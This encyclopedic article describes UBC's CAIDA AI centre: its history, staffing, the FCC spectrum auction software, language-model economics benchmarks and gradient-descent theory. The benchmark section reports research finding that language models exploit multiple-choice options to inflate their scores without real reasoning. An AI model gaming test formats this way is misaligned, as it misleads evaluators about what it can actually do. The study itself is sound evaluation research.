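# CAIDA: the University of British Columbia's Centre for Artificial Intelligence Decision-making and Action

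## What CAIDA is, how it began and how it is staffed

The Centre for Artificial Intelligence Decision-making and Action (CAIDA) is the main AI research organisation of the University of British Columbia (UBC), a public university in Vancouver, Canada. It is a network that, by its own count, brings together over 100 professors, along with their research associates, from 30 departments, schools and institutes. They study AI systems that make decisions or take actions, and the underlying techniques, such as machine learning and automated reasoning. CAIDA is part of UBC's Institute for Computing, Information and Cognitive Systems (ICICS) and belongs to CLAIRE, a European network of AI laboratories. It is unrelated to the internet-measurement centre in San Diego that has the same acronym.

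### Who belongs, and what the centre does itself

Any UBC faculty member who works in AI can ask to join by writing to the centre's research coordinator. Members keep their posts in their home departments and run their own laboratories there.

CAIDA's membership list, *Researchers Focused on Fundamental Methods in AI*, gives each member's home department. The first 38 people mostly develop AI methods and tend to publish at big AI conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML; 23 of them are in computer science. Well over 100 others follow, and their connection to AI varies widely. Jason Hein in chemistry builds laboratories that run their own experiments, Benjamin Perrin in law studies AI in policing, and Kaitlyn Gaynor in zoology uses computer vision to monitor wildlife.

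Because membership is so loose, members' work can easily be mistaken for the centre's own. In May 2020, for instance, CAIDA's *Latest News* carried stories about a video-game animation project with Electronic Arts, a network of AI-assisted ultrasound scanners for Covid-19, and Ada, a self-driving laboratory for thin-film materials, all of which were the work of members and their partners. The seven papers by members that ICML accepted that year are likewise evidence of the members' productivity, and would presumably exist without the centre.

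As an organization, CAIDA mostly brings people together. It runs three seminar series, on AI and fundamentals, AI and applications, and AI and ethics, which have drawn more than 2,000 attendees since September 2019, according to CAIDA's *Events*. A showcase of AI in British Columbia in November 2020 had over 700 registrants, and an open house in 2021 had almost 200. The centre also holds job fairs and industry outreach days, and it represents UBC's AI researchers to outside bodies, including CIFAR (the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research) and Canada's Digital Technology Supercluster, an industry consortium.

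The ordinary calendar is quieter, with ten entries in CAIDA's *Past Events* from mid-December 2024 to late June 2025. Four are monthly faculty lunches, open only to members and meant to start collaborations between departments. Four are seminars in the centre's own series, two on fundamentals, two on applications and none on ethics. In one of the fundamentals talks, Ori Plonsky of the Technion in Israel discussed predicting human choices by combining behavioural theories with machine learning. The other two entries are an event hosted by the Department of Statistics and an all-day tutorial for science faculty and postdocs on whether machine learning suits their projects. The seminars have continued since. In February 2026 Dongwook Yoon, a member from computer science, gave a talk, CAIDA's *Teaching with AI Is a Design Problem* (2026), that drew on three research studies and several courses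 in which instructors had used AI tools.

Most of CAIDA's sponsors are other parts of the university: ICICS, the departments of Computer Science and of Electrical and Computer Engineering, and the faculties of Science and of Applied Science. The others are Microsoft and the Pacific Institute for Mathematical Sciences. The list of sponsors doesn't include amounts. The large sums go to professors and posts, through two schemes described below.

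### Launch, directors and growth

In an undated notice, ICICS announced the launch and reported a network of over 50 professors. The centre existed by the end of 2018, because an item of 27 December 2018 in CAIDA's *Latest News* describes Sara Mostafavi, then an assistant professor of statistics at UBC, as a CAIDA member. The earliest events in CAIDA's *Past Events*, an older list, are from February 2019. Late 2018 is therefore a reasonable guess for the launch, though it could have been earlier.

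Alan Mackworth, a computer scientist who works on constraint-based AI, was the founding director. CAIDA gave him that title on 31 October 2019, in an item about an award, but he may already have stepped down by then, because people remain "founding director" after they leave the job. Kevin Leyton-Brown, who works on game theory and AI, was director by 17 November 2020, when CAIDA referred to him as such. His home page, *Kevin Leyton-Brown*, which has news from 2026, lists the directorship as a current post. Mackworth is now an emeritus member.

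The membership has grown steadily from the original 50 or so. CAIDA's undated profile on the ticketing site Eventbrite lists 83 professors in 24 units. It probably predates August 2021, when the centre reported over 100 professors in 27 units. By 15 December 2025 the figure was 144, according to CAIDA's *Academic experts and industry leaders gather to discuss AI's potential* (2025), and the current list has about 150 names, excluding emeritus members. The network has therefore nearly tripled in about eight years. In departments far from computer science, the growth seems to come at least partly from existing faculty rather than new hires, since a professor who has been at UBC for decades can start using machine learning and join by email.

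### Why prediction is not enough

The centre's name emphasizes decision-making and action, and CAIDA's *AI Systems for Decision-Making* explains why. Machine learning has become very good at perception and prediction, but even if it worked as well as possible, somebody would still have to decide what to do with the predictions.

In one of CAIDA's examples, a mining company has a good predictive model of where minerals lie, but the model alone does not determine where to drill test holes. That decision also depends on future commodity prices, the costs of acquiring the rights, operating and extracting in each area, and the interests of the various people affected. Two companies with the same model could reasonably drill in different places.

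CAIDA places decision systems on a scale of autonomy. At one end, human experts use AI to think through a single high-stakes decision. A large example is the reallocation of American broadcast spectrum, which the next section covers. A much smaller one is a pilot study at UBC on how to handle storm water at a campus building called Orchard Commons. The experts and stakeholders made the decision themselves, but they used an AI system to state and refine their preferences so that they could spend their discussion on the points where they fundamentally disagreed.

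Mixed-initiative systems fall in the middle. In these, a person and an AI share responsibility for decisions, and the person can override the AI. They suit decisions that come up quickly and repeatedly. In medicine, a system might recommend a diagnosis or treatment that the clinician or patient is free to reject. People need to be able to tell when to reject a recommendation, so CAIDA wants such systems to justify their recommendations in terms the people involved can understand. It also asks for certifiable fairness between groups of patients and guarantees against harmful mistakes. CAIDA does not claim that existing medical systems meet these requirements. The other example is tutoring software that assesses a student's ability and mood. It will sometimes get these wrong, so CAIDA proposes that it offer suggestions the student can discuss and refine.

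At the far end, the system acts alone, as with advanced autopilots and closed-loop medical devices that deliver a drug and adjust the dose. Because nobody is positioned to step in, people have to check the system beforehand or afterwards, so CAIDA asks for provable safety properties and systems that people can audit.

The weakest part of the account is its treatment of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a score for the results and adjusts. CAIDA calls the method powerful but objects that random trial and error is not viable for many of the problems it cares about, since a drone would have to crash repeatedly before it learned to fly. It adds that the results tend to be black boxes that are hard to verify. The second objection is serious, but the first applies mainly to learning in the physical world. A crash in a simulator does almost no harm, though the simulator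 may not be close enough to reality. Many members evidently find the method useful. Michiel van de Panne, who works on computer animation and robotics, and Jeff Clune both list deep reinforcement learning among their interests. The page describes what the centre set out to emphasise, and members don't have to follow it.

### How a Canada CIFAR AI Chair works

Several of the best-known members hold a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a research award that professors hold in addition to their ordinary university jobs.

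The money comes originally from the federal government, which announced a national AI strategy in its March 2017 budget and renewed it four years later. Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Canada’s AI research program names final batch of professors*, for the business publication The Logic, that CIFAR administers the chairs with a fund of $162.2 million (all sums here are in Canadian dollars unless marked otherwise). A chair lasts five years and can be renewed. The award helps universities and AI institutes pay for the professor and their laboratory, including graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. In May 2026 CIFAR committed $24 million to 42 chairs. Divided evenly, that is about $570,000 each, or a little under $115,000 a year, which would support a few students, though the actual awards may well differ.

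CAIDA explained in June 2021 that every chair must also be associated with one of Canada's three national AI institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal or the Vector Institute in Toronto. Vancouver has no such institute, so a UBC professor who wins a chair becomes an affiliate of one in another city while continuing to work at UBC. CAIDA has no formal role in this arrangement, because it doesn't award the chairs and isn't one of the institutes that can host them.

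In the early years under the rule, chairs were heavily concentrated in the three cities. By April 2019 CIFAR had given only eight chairs to researchers whose main academic post was elsewhere, according to CAIDA's *UBC lands four more CIFAR AI Chairs* (2019). Six of the eight were in Vancouver, five at UBC and one at neighbouring Simon Fraser University (SFU).

Mostafavi was UBC's first, in 2018. The four who followed in April 2019 were all computer scientists:

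- Kevin Leyton-Brown, with Amii
- Mark Schmidt, who works on machine learning and optimisation, with Amii
- Leonid Sigal, who works on computer vision, with the Vector Institute
- Frank Wood, who works on probabilistic programming, with Mila

Danica Sutherland and Mijung Park joined them in June 2021, both with Amii. The programme helped UBC recruit Park. UBC Computer Science's *New talent at UBC grows B.C.’s AI research expertise* (2021) describes Park's move from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, where Park led a research group and worked on privacy-preserving machine learning. The 2019 awards went to people UBC already employed, so if anything those chairs helped to keep them. UBC counted six chairs in August 2021, which matches the 2019 and 2021 appointments if Mostafavi, whom CAIDA now lists as an emeritus member, is excluded.

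The latest round of Canada CIFAR AI Chairs came on 21 May 2026. UBC Computer Science's *CIFAR selects 3 UBC professors as new Canada CIFAR AI Chairs* names Hila Gonen, Mathias Lécuyer and Serena Wang, whose research covers language models, trustworthy systems and the evaluation of AI. CIFAR renewed Sutherland and Clune at the same time. Davidson (2026), *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent*, lists Clune with the Vector Institute and the other four with Amii. The programme now supports 143 chairs across Canada.

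These are not all of UBC's chairs. In December 2025, before the latest round, CAIDA counted 17 chair holders across British Columbia, including SFU. A prominent role in the centre does not imply a chair. Cristina Conati, for example, who studies explainable AI and intelligent tutoring, helps steer the hiring cluster described below, but the roughly $40,000 she won from CIFAR in 2019 came from a different scheme and funded a workshop on trust in AI.

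The May 2026 awards used up the fund. Hemmadi reported that CIFAR and the three institutes had asked Ottawa in July 2025 for another $186 million to extend the programme to 2036, and that the government had not agreed by the time of the announcement. It was instead preparing a wider update of the national strategy. The 2026 chairs run until 2031, and all existing chairs had funding until at least March 2027. Every UBC chair depends on federal funding decisions like this one.

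### AIM-SI, the hiring cluster

CAIDA has been more directly involved in staffing through Artificial Intelligence Methods for Scientific Impact (AIM-SI, pronounced "aim sci"), a cluster of faculty within the centre. CAIDA won a hiring grant from the Faculty of Science in August 2021, and its *Notable Stories from 2021* dates the public announcement to 31 August. The university valued the investment at $23 million. CAIDA's *UBC’s Big New Investment in AI for Scientific Impact* describes a plan to hire five new assistant professors within two years, two in computer science, two in statistics and one in mathematics. The President's Academic Excellence Initiative, a university-wide recruitment programme, funded the posts.

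The cluster sought people who develop AI methods and want to use them with scientists in other fields. UBC's researchers were getting more requests for teaching and collaboration than they could meet. There was also some concern about falling behind. CAIDA writes that UBC's strength in AI methods had been at a "steady state" for fifteen years while other leading institutions rapidly added AI faculty.

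UBC made six hires, and bringing them all in took more than two years. Geoff Pleiss started in statistics in 2023 and Ahmet Alacaoglu in mathematics in 2024. Saifuddin Syed in statistics and Peter West and Peter Yichen Chen in computer science all started in 2025, and Serena Wang was due in computer science in 2026. Chen's post was not in the original plan, and the Department of Computer Science paid for it entirely from its own funds. Wang is both an AIM-SI hire and a new Canada CIFAR AI Chair.

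Leyton-Brown directs both the cluster and the centre. The other members of the cluster's steering committee are Alexandre Bouchard-Côté from statistics, Conati and van de Panne from computer science, and Ozgur Yilmaz from mathematics. According to the announcement, the cluster would include 14 existing professors as well as the new ones. The list of collaborators has since grown to 27, including two of the hires, Alacaoglu and Pleiss. The departments employ the new professors, but the centre won the grant, and without it UBC might not have created five of these posts, or might not have devoted them to AI. There is no other recorded evidence that CAIDA has affected who works at the university.

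### Teaching and the 2026 summit

UBC's newest AI teaching has a similar overlap of people. In autumn 2026 the university introduced AI 100, an introductory course that requires no programming and is open to all students on the Vancouver campus, with about 350 places in three sections. UBC Faculty of Science's *New curriculum preps undergrads for an AI-driven future* (2026) describes a first part on how AI systems work and where they fail, and a second half in which students work in teams and labs to apply AI tools to projects in their own subjects. The course covers the social effects of AI throughout, and the timetable entry, UBC's *Introduction to Artificial Intelligence*, adds philosophical implications and plausible futures for the technology. It also lists Leyton-Brown as an instructor. However, the Department of Computer Science developed the course, according to UBC's *Developing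 a new low-barrier introductory course in AI*, and CAIDA's part was to pass on the news. The department also launched an AI option for its own students at the same time, which fills the last two years of the degree with courses such as deep learning, natural language processing and computer vision.

The BC AI Research-to-Adoption Summit, held in Vancouver on 7 May 2026, followed the same pattern. Nearly 250 people from universities, companies and government discussed how AI research in the province could reach practical use. The computing departments of SFU and UBC hosted the summit, having held a smaller evening event in late 2025 for around 40 academics and business leaders. SFU School of Computing Science's *Inaugural SFU-UBC AI Summit Advances AI Collaboration Across B.C* (2026) lists CAIDA among more than ten sponsors and partners, including the Vector Institute and several companies.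 Joanna McGrenere, one of the lead organisers, is a CAIDA member and co-head of UBC's computing department.

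## Game theory and market design

CAIDA's largest example of AI supporting a single high-stakes decision is the incentive auction that the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ran from March 2016 to March 2017. The FCC bought broadcasting rights from television stations, moved the remaining stations onto fewer channels and sold the freed spectrum to wireless companies. Kevin Leyton-Brown, now the centre's director, and students at UBC built the software that checked whether the remaining stations would fit into the reduced set of channels. The auction probably ended before the centre existed, so credit for the software belongs to them rather than to CAIDA.

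People made the main decisions: Congress ordered the reallocation in 2012, and the FCC chose the rules. According to CAIDA, AI techniques helped people analyse proposed rules, simulate bidders and design the fitting algorithm.

### Two linked auctions

Wireless internet needs large, unbroken blocks of spectrum. A company buying a block station by station would have needed every broadcaster in it to agree, and any one of them could have held out for a very high price. The 2012 law removed that power. It guaranteed every station interference-free coverage on some channel, but not necessarily its existing one, as Newman, Fréchette and Leyton-Brown (2017) explain in *Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking*. If a station refused to sell, the FCC could move it to a channel that another station in the area had given up.

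The FCC therefore ran a reverse auction, in which stations sold their rights, and a forward auction, in which wireless companies bid for the spectrum. It began with a target for how much spectrum to clear. When the companies' bids did not cover the cost, the FCC lowered the target and ran both auctions again. This took four stages, for which Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues (2025), in *Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction*, give these figures:

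| Stage | Spectrum to clear | Stations demanded | Wireless companies offered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 126 MHz | US$86.4 billion | US$23.1 billion |
| 2 | 114 MHz | US$54.6 billion | US$21.5 billion |
| 3 | 108 MHz | US$40.3 billion | US$19.7 billion |
| 4 | 84 MHz | US$10.1 billion | US$19.6 billion |

Newman and colleagues put the final revenue slightly higher, at US$19.8 billion. Of that, US$10.05 billion went to 175 broadcasters. More than US$7 billion remained after costs, and the government used it to pay down the national debt. Most of the 175 stations went off the air, while 30 moved to a less valuable band. Ten local markets received three-quarters of the money.

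### How the falling price works

Each participating station starts with a high offer, which it can accept, or it can leave the auction and stay on the air. The price then falls in steps. Before each cut, the software checks whether the station would still fit on the available channels alongside all the stations staying on the air. If it would, the station gets the lower offer and chooses again. Otherwise, its price freezes and it sells at the last price it accepted.

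Suppose there is one channel and three stations, A, B and C. B interferes with both A and C, but A and C don't interfere with each other, so the channel can hold either B alone or A and C together. The stations are worth 3, 7 and 2 to their owners, who are all offered the same price to stop broadcasting, starting at 10 and falling. At 7, B's owner would rather keep broadcasting, so B leaves the auction and takes the channel. A and C no longer fit, and each receives 7. The government pays a total of 14, and the channel goes to its more valuable use, since A and C together are worth only 5.

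An owner with one station has no reason to bluff. Leaving while the price is above the station's value gives up a possible profit, and staying in when the price is below that value risks selling at a loss.

If the values of A, B and C are instead 5, 7 and 5, B still leaves first, at 7, and the government again buys A and C for 14. Keeping A and C on the air would have preserved 10 in value rather than 7. Because the auction compares stations one at a time, it can keep a station on the air even when the two it blocks are worth more together.

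In the real auction, the FCC set each station's price by multiplying a common base price by a score. The score was proportional to the square root of the product of the population the station reached and its number of interference constraints. If A, B and C reach equally many people, B's two conflicts make its price √2 (about 1.41) times that of the others. With values of 5, 7 and 5, A and C now leave when the base price reaches 5. B's offer is then 7.07, so B freezes at that price and the more valuable pair stays on the air. In the original case, with values of 3, 7 and 2, B leaves when the base price is 4.95, and the government buys A and C for 9.90 in total instead of 14.

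### Checking the fit

The problem of assigning channels to stations involved 2,990 stations in the United States and Canada and about 2.6 million constraints, each ruling out a particular pair of channels for a particular pair of stations. It is a harder version of graph colouring, which requires colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points have the same colour. Such problems are NP-complete, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

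The auction needed tens of thousands of these checks. They had to run one after another because each depended on earlier results, and each had only minutes to finish. When the checker ran out of time, the auction treated the station as not fitting. This ensured that the FCC never promised a channel it couldn't find, but it also meant that the FCC bought some stations unnecessarily or paid too much for them.

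The UBC group's checker, SATFC, turns the question into a satisfiability (SAT) problem. Each variable represents whether a certain station is on a certain channel. The solver looks for an assignment that gives every station a channel and contains no forbidden pair. A problem with all the stations had 73,187 variables and 2.9 million conditions.

Researchers usually design a solver for a problem like this by hand, through trial and error. The UBC group instead wrote software with 191 adjustable settings and used automatic algorithm configuration to choose them. A program called SMAC tested settings on problems from the FCC's auction simulations, fitted a model to the results, and used the model to pick promising settings to try next. It also tried random settings to avoid getting stuck.

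One setting determined which of two existing solvers to use, clasp or SATenstein. Clasp searches systematically and can prove that no arrangement exists, while SATenstein starts from a flawed arrangement and tries to repair it. Other settings enabled shortcuts specific to the auction. For instance, the checker always has a working arrangement for the stations already placed, so it can try moving only the new station's neighbours. It can also reuse old answers: if a set of stations fits, so does any subset of it, and if a set doesn't fit, adding more stations won't help.

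Even a well-tuned solver is slow on some problems that another solves quickly. The group therefore used Hydra, a method that ran the configuration process eight times. Each run was meant to find the solver that would most improve the set already chosen, even if that solver performed poorly on its own. The eight resulting solvers could run in parallel on a standard eight-core workstation.

### What the tests and simulations measured

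Newman, Fréchette and Leyton-Brown tested SATFC on 10,000 problems from 20 simulated auctions, excluding the easy cases (more than 97% of the total) in which the new station could be added without moving any others. SATFC solved 88% of the hard problems within a second and 96% within a minute. The best off-the-shelf SAT solver solved 80% within a minute, and 20 such solvers running in parallel solved only 82%.

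They compared the auction with a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction, which finds the most valuable possible set of stations to keep on the air. They could not compute that optimum for the whole country, so they used 218 stations around New York. On average, the auction with SATFC lost 4.8% more broadcasting value than the optimum and cost 24% less than VCG. The flaw in the 5, 7, 5 example therefore seems small in practice, at least around New York and with simulated owners who bid honestly.

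In the national simulations, failing to settle a small share of hard checks could make the auction much more expensive. SATFC settled 99.90% of all checks, and picoSAT, an off-the-shelf solver, settled 99.77%, but the auctions with picoSAT cost about 50% more, a difference of US$987 million. A simple checker that never moves a station once it has a channel settled 98%, and its auctions cost 3.55 times as much as those with SATFC.

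The dollar amounts are less reliable than the ratios, because they imply that a simulated national auction with SATFC cost about US$2 billion, a fifth of what the FCC paid. The people who built the solver also ran the tests, and some of their funding came from Auctionomics, a company that Leyton-Brown advises.

Two Stanford economists, Paul Milgrom and Ilya Segal, joined the UBC group for another set of simulations, reported in *Assessing Economic Outcomes in Simulated Reverse Clock Auctions for Radio Spectrum* (Newman, Leyton-Brown and colleagues, 2017). In these simulations, the FCC's price formula cut payments by 31% compared with a single common price, but it also reduced efficiency. The 5, 7, 5 example, where the formula also improves efficiency, is therefore not typical.

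### Criticism of the auction

Outside assessments are mostly favourable. The lectures in *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) use the auction as their case study of computer science's influence on real auctions. Doraszelski and colleagues call it "a triumph of modern market design", but they also make the most serious published criticism, which concerns owners of several stations. The argument that honest bidding is best assumes that each bidder has only one station to sell.

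In their example, only one of three stations can stay on the air. The stations are worth 100, 300 and 500, and the opening price is 900. One firm owns the two cheaper stations. If everyone bids honestly, the 500 station drops out when the price falls to 500, and the firm sells both of its stations at that price for a profit of 600. The firm does better if it keeps its 300 station out of the auction. That station then takes the channel, and the price for the other two freezes at 900. The firm makes a profit of 800 on the station it sells and still owns the other. The government still buys two stations but pays 1,800 instead of 1,000.

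Doraszelski and colleagues estimated the stations' values from commercial data and simulated the auction with the actual pattern of ownership. Withholding raised total payments by 13.5% at the final target of 84 MHz and by 42.4% at the initial target of 126 MHz. If the lower percentage carries over to the real auction, withholding added about US$1.2 billion. The behaviour of private equity firms that bought stations before the auction is consistent with this simulated effect. They sold 40% of those stations in the auction and soon afterwards sold another 54% at a loss. Withholding probably doesn't explain why the first target failed, because even without a 42.4% markup the stations would have demanded about US$61 billion, against offers of US$23.1 billion.

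The FCC could have shrunk the increase by 71% to 89% with a fairly simple rule that stopped owners from withdrawing only the stations that were unlikely to earn much. The best defence of the actual rules is probably that the auction was voluntary, and tighter restrictions might have kept some owners away. Milgrom and Segal regarded participation as a primary concern, and only 1,029 of the 2,194 eligible stations took part. The simulations assume that everyone participates, so they can't show whether tighter restrictions would have reduced participation.

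A separate criticism concerns the assignment stage, in which the winning wireless companies bid for particular frequencies. *Designing Core-Selecting Payment Rules* cites work by Ausubel and Baranov showing that this stage often raised little revenue, and in three cases none. This criticism doesn't apply to SATFC, which was used on the television side.

### Leyton-Brown's wider record

SATFC's methods came out of longer-running work on using machine learning to make algorithms faster. Leyton-Brown developed the first methods for using machine learning to characterise how algorithms perform, and won 22 medals at international SAT competitions between 2003 and 2012. The University of British Columbia's *Biography* lists two widely used programs from this research. SATzilla combines several SAT solvers, and AutoWEKA chooses a type of machine-learning model and tunes its settings. Leyton-Brown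 also helped design an electronic market that linked Ugandan farmers with buyers for surplus crops.

In 2026 Leyton-Brown won the ACM-AAAI Allen Newell Award for "fundamental contributions to artificial intelligence and ...".

### Testing economic rationality in language models

More recently, Leyton-Brown's group has studied whether language models are reliable enough to make economic decisions themselves. *STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) divides economic rationality into 64 abilities, or "elements", ranging from arithmetic and ignoring sunk costs to choosing the best reply to an opponent's move. For 49 of the elements, the researchers wrote template questions and had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo produce 24,500 multiple-choice versions, varying in subject and difficulty. People checked a tenth of them and judged 98.5% of those valid.

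The group tested 14 models. GPT-4 Turbo answered 63.6% of the questions correctly, GPT-3.5 Turbo 61.7%, and Llama-2 70b, the best open model, 41.7%. GPT-4 Turbo did well on easy questions but no better than guessing on the harder ones about games. These scores are out of date and don't indicate what current models can do.

STEER mostly covers strategic situations. *STEER-ME* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2025) added 58 elements of ordinary microeconomics, in which buyers and sellers take market prices as given. The group also automated more of the question writing so that it could replace questions that models might have seen in training. Of 27 models, OpenAI's o1-preview was the most accurate on all 13 elements it was tested on. The others often solved a more familiar problem than the one they were given. When asked for the cheapest way to reach a given level of satisfaction, GPT-4o instead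 maximized satisfaction for a given budget in half of its wrong answers.

The more lasting finding is that accuracy depended on the test format. On profit-maximisation questions, models often tried each answer option in the formula and picked the best, which requires no economic reasoning. When the researchers hid the options until the model had finished its reasoning, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 33.2% to 27.1%, about two points from random guessing. With no options, no model they tested scored above 10%, though they did not run o1-preview this way.

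Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) then tested whether the problem was general in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, comparing 27 models on 15 benchmarks, including STEER-ME. Large models typically scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they could reason over the options than when they had to produce an answer themselves. OpenAI's o3 reached 77% without options, whereas nearly all the reasoning models exceeded 90% with them. Qwen3 32B beat guessing by 13 points without seeing the questions, so the options alone contained some of the information. Using harder wrong answers did not reliably fix this. The earlier STEER scores also came from multiple-choice questions, so they may overstate what those models could do.

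Newer models still have weaknesses in strategic settings. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), a study from outside the group, used a version of matching pennies, a game in which a predictable player loses and the best strategy is to choose at random with the right probabilities. An opponent who had studied a model's past choices could earn 23.6% more than the equilibrium payoff against GPT-6 Luna, 25.8% more against Claude Haiku 5.5 and 15.9% more against Gemini 3.8 Flash. None of these is its maker's strongest model. When the models had access to a randomiser, the gains fell to 3.7%, −1.5% and 6.6%, and only Gemini's was clearly above zero. Much of the weakness therefore seems to lie in producing random choices rather than in working out the strategy, although the author chose these analyses after reading the models' replies.

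## Machine learning, computer vision and explanations for users

The language models that Leyton-Brown's group tested all learned through some variant of gradient descent. Mark Schmidt, another CAIDA computer scientist, studies why this method works and how to make it faster.

A model has adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a loss function f that measures how badly the model fits its training examples. Gradient descent works out the gradient ∇f, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters the opposite way:

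xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − α∇f(xₖ)

xₖ stands for the parameters after k steps, and α is the step size. Training is very slow if α is too small, but a step can overshoot and increase the loss if α is too large.

### A guarantee without convexity

The textbook guarantee that gradient methods converge quickly requires the function being minimised, f, to be strongly convex, which roughly means that it curves upward everywhere by at least some fixed amount. Many ordinary problems don't meet this requirement, including least squares when several parameter settings fit the data equally well. In *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016) revived a weaker requirement from 1963. In October 2026, UBC reported that ECML PKDD, a European machine-learning conference, had recognised the paper for its lasting impact over the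 past decade.

The Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition is that, for some μ > 0 and every x,

½‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ μ(f(x) − f*)

where f* is the lowest possible loss. Wherever the loss is far above its minimum, the slope has to be steep, so gradient descent can't stall halfway down. The function may still have many minima, and it may curve downward in places.

The proof also needs a limit on how quickly the gradient changes. If the gradients at two points never differ by more than L times the distance between the points, then

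f(y) ≤ f(x) + ∇f(x)·(y − x) + (L/2)‖y − x‖²

Now take a step of size 1/L, so that y − x = −∇f(x)/L. The middle term becomes −‖∇f(x)‖²/L and the last becomes +‖∇f(x)‖²/(2L), so the loss falls by at least ‖∇f(x)‖²/(2L). By the PL condition, ‖∇f(x)‖² is at least 2μ(f(x) − f*). The step therefore removes at least a fraction μ/L of the remaining error, and after k steps

f(xₖ) − f* ≤ (1 − μ/L)ᵏ (f(x₀) − f*)

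Nothing in this argument uses convexity. It is also shorter than the usual proof for strongly convex functions.

The paper's non-convex example is f(x) = x² + 3sin²(x), which is shaped like a rippled bowl. Its slope is 2x + 3sin(2x) and its curvature is 2 + 6cos(2x), which varies between −4 and 8, so L = 8. With the paper's value of μ = 1/32, each step removes at least 1/256 of the error, so 1,765 steps are guaranteed to reduce it at least a thousandfold.

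Actual progress can be much faster than the guarantee. Starting from x = 3, eight steps reduce the error from 9.06 to about 0.001. Progress is slowest near x = 2.2, where the slope drops to about 1.5 but never reaches zero. Part of the gap arises because the chosen μ is smaller than necessary. The condition holds on this function up to about μ = 0.175, which would reduce the guarantee to roughly 310 steps. The rest arises because the bound is calculated as if every step started from the worst point on the curve.

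Researchers had proposed several other substitutes for strong convexity, often with long proofs. Karimi and colleagues showed that all but one of the main ones imply the PL condition, so a single short proof could replace many of the long ones. This proof covers least squares, and also logistic regression as long as the parameters stay within a bounded region. The one substitute that doesn't imply the PL condition, quadratic growth, is weaker, but it allows local minima where gradient descent can get stuck.

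### Where large networks break the assumptions

Neither assumption holds for a typical deep network. The PL condition implies that any point with zero gradient is a global minimum, and Karimi and colleagues note that deep networks usually have zero-gradient points that are not global minima. There is also no finite L, so a step size of 1/L would be zero.

Schmidt took up this problem in an invited ICML tutorial, *Is numerical optimization theory irrelevant to machine learning practice in 2026?* (2026). Schmidt was blunt about how little theory has contributed to the methods people use. Adam, a very popular method that in effect gives each parameter its own step size, came with a faulty analysis and performs terribly on some simple functions, but it is still hard to beat. In one track of a 2024 competition, the baseline was a version of Adam called AdamW, and the only entry that outperformed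 it was AdamW with different step sizes.

Schmidt keeps the theory but drops its most pessimistic parts. A single L describes the most sharply curved place on the function, even if training spends most of its time somewhere flatter. *Glocal Smoothness* (2025), which Schmidt wrote with Curtis Fox and two others, uses L for the whole function and a smaller constant, L*, near the solution. The best plan is to take steps of 1/L at first and 1/L* later. Nobody knows either constant in advance, or when to switch, but some practical methods that search for a good step size are as fast as this ideal plan.

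In logistic regression on data that the model can separate perfectly, the usual estimate of L is ‖X‖²/4, where X is the table of training data. Once the model gives every correct answer a probability above 0.99, the figure falls to about ‖X‖²/100, so steps can be 25 times longer.

Steps that look harmful when analyzed one at a time can even help overall. In one of the tutorial's examples, 24 steps of 2.1/L, each above the safe limit of 2/L, followed by one step of 1/L, ended closer to the solution than 25 steps of 1/L. The long steps bounced from side to side across a steep valley while moving quickly along its floor, and the short step then settled at the bottom.

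### The largest steps that still converge

In *Flatland*, Schmidt's group and researchers in Munich looked for the largest steps that still let gradient descent converge (Galli, Fox and colleagues, 2026). The key quantity is sharpness, the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. Other researchers had found in experiments that, with a fixed step size α, sharpness tends to climb to about 2/α and stay there. The loss then jumps up and down but still falls over time, a state known as the edge of stability.

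The new method chooses α again at every step. It tries a value and checks whether the resulting loss is far enough below a reference value. If it is, the method keeps doubling α until the test fails, then goes back to the last value that passed. Otherwise, it halves α until the test passes. Because the reference can be higher than the current loss, the loss can rise for a while. Galli and colleagues proved that the gradient still shrinks to zero under fairly mild conditions, without needing a global L.

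A zero gradient doesn't guarantee a useful model, however. In tests on image classification, some networks quickly got stuck in extremely flat regions, where they guessed at random. For a problem with K classes and a squared-error loss, sharpness can't go below 2/K, because the constant terms in the network's last layer contribute that much curvature. The failed runs reached exactly 2/K early, for example within 100 steps. Gradients in the inner layers then dropped to around 0.0001, and in at least one layer more than 95% of the neurons output approximately zero. With ten classes, the loss stayed at 0.09, the loss from giving every class a probability of one tenth.

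These are saddle points, nearly level places from which some directions lead down, and the PL condition rules them out. If sharpness settles near 2/α, a step size of K pushes it to its minimum of 2/K, so the researchers kept the step size α below K. With this cap, runs that had failed succeeded, and the method often reached better test accuracy than a competitor that measures curvature directly.

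The result is a counterexample to the popular idea that flatter solutions are better, though it comes from small experiments. Each network trained on only 5,000 images, and in the main tests every training step used all of them, which is impractical for large models. In preliminary tests, networks that used random batches also trained poorly after reaching very flat regions early, as did vision transformers, a newer kind of image network. Galli and colleagues don't yet know why large steps lead to these regions so easily.

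### Noise, rare words and images

Large models learn from small random batches of examples, a procedure called stochastic gradient descent (SGD), so each step follows only an estimate of the gradient. According to the ICML tutorial, the loss will fall on average if

α < (2/L) × 1/(1 + σ²/‖∇f‖²)

where σ² measures how much the gradient varies from one example to another. If σ² is nine times the squared gradient, the limit is a tenth of what it would be without noise. Averaging over a batch of nine examples raises it to half.

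This explains a familiar pattern in training. Early on, the gradient is large and large steps work. Near a solution, the gradient shrinks but the noise often doesn't, so progress becomes erratic unless the step size falls or the batch grows. Karimi and colleagues had already proved a version of this. Under the PL condition with a constant step size α, the guaranteed error shrinks quickly to a floor proportional to α.

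Coping with noise can't be the main reason Adam outperforms SGD. Frederik Kunstner, then Schmidt's doctoral student, and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the batch size. Adam did no better than SGD with small, noisy batches, but its lead grew as the batches got larger.

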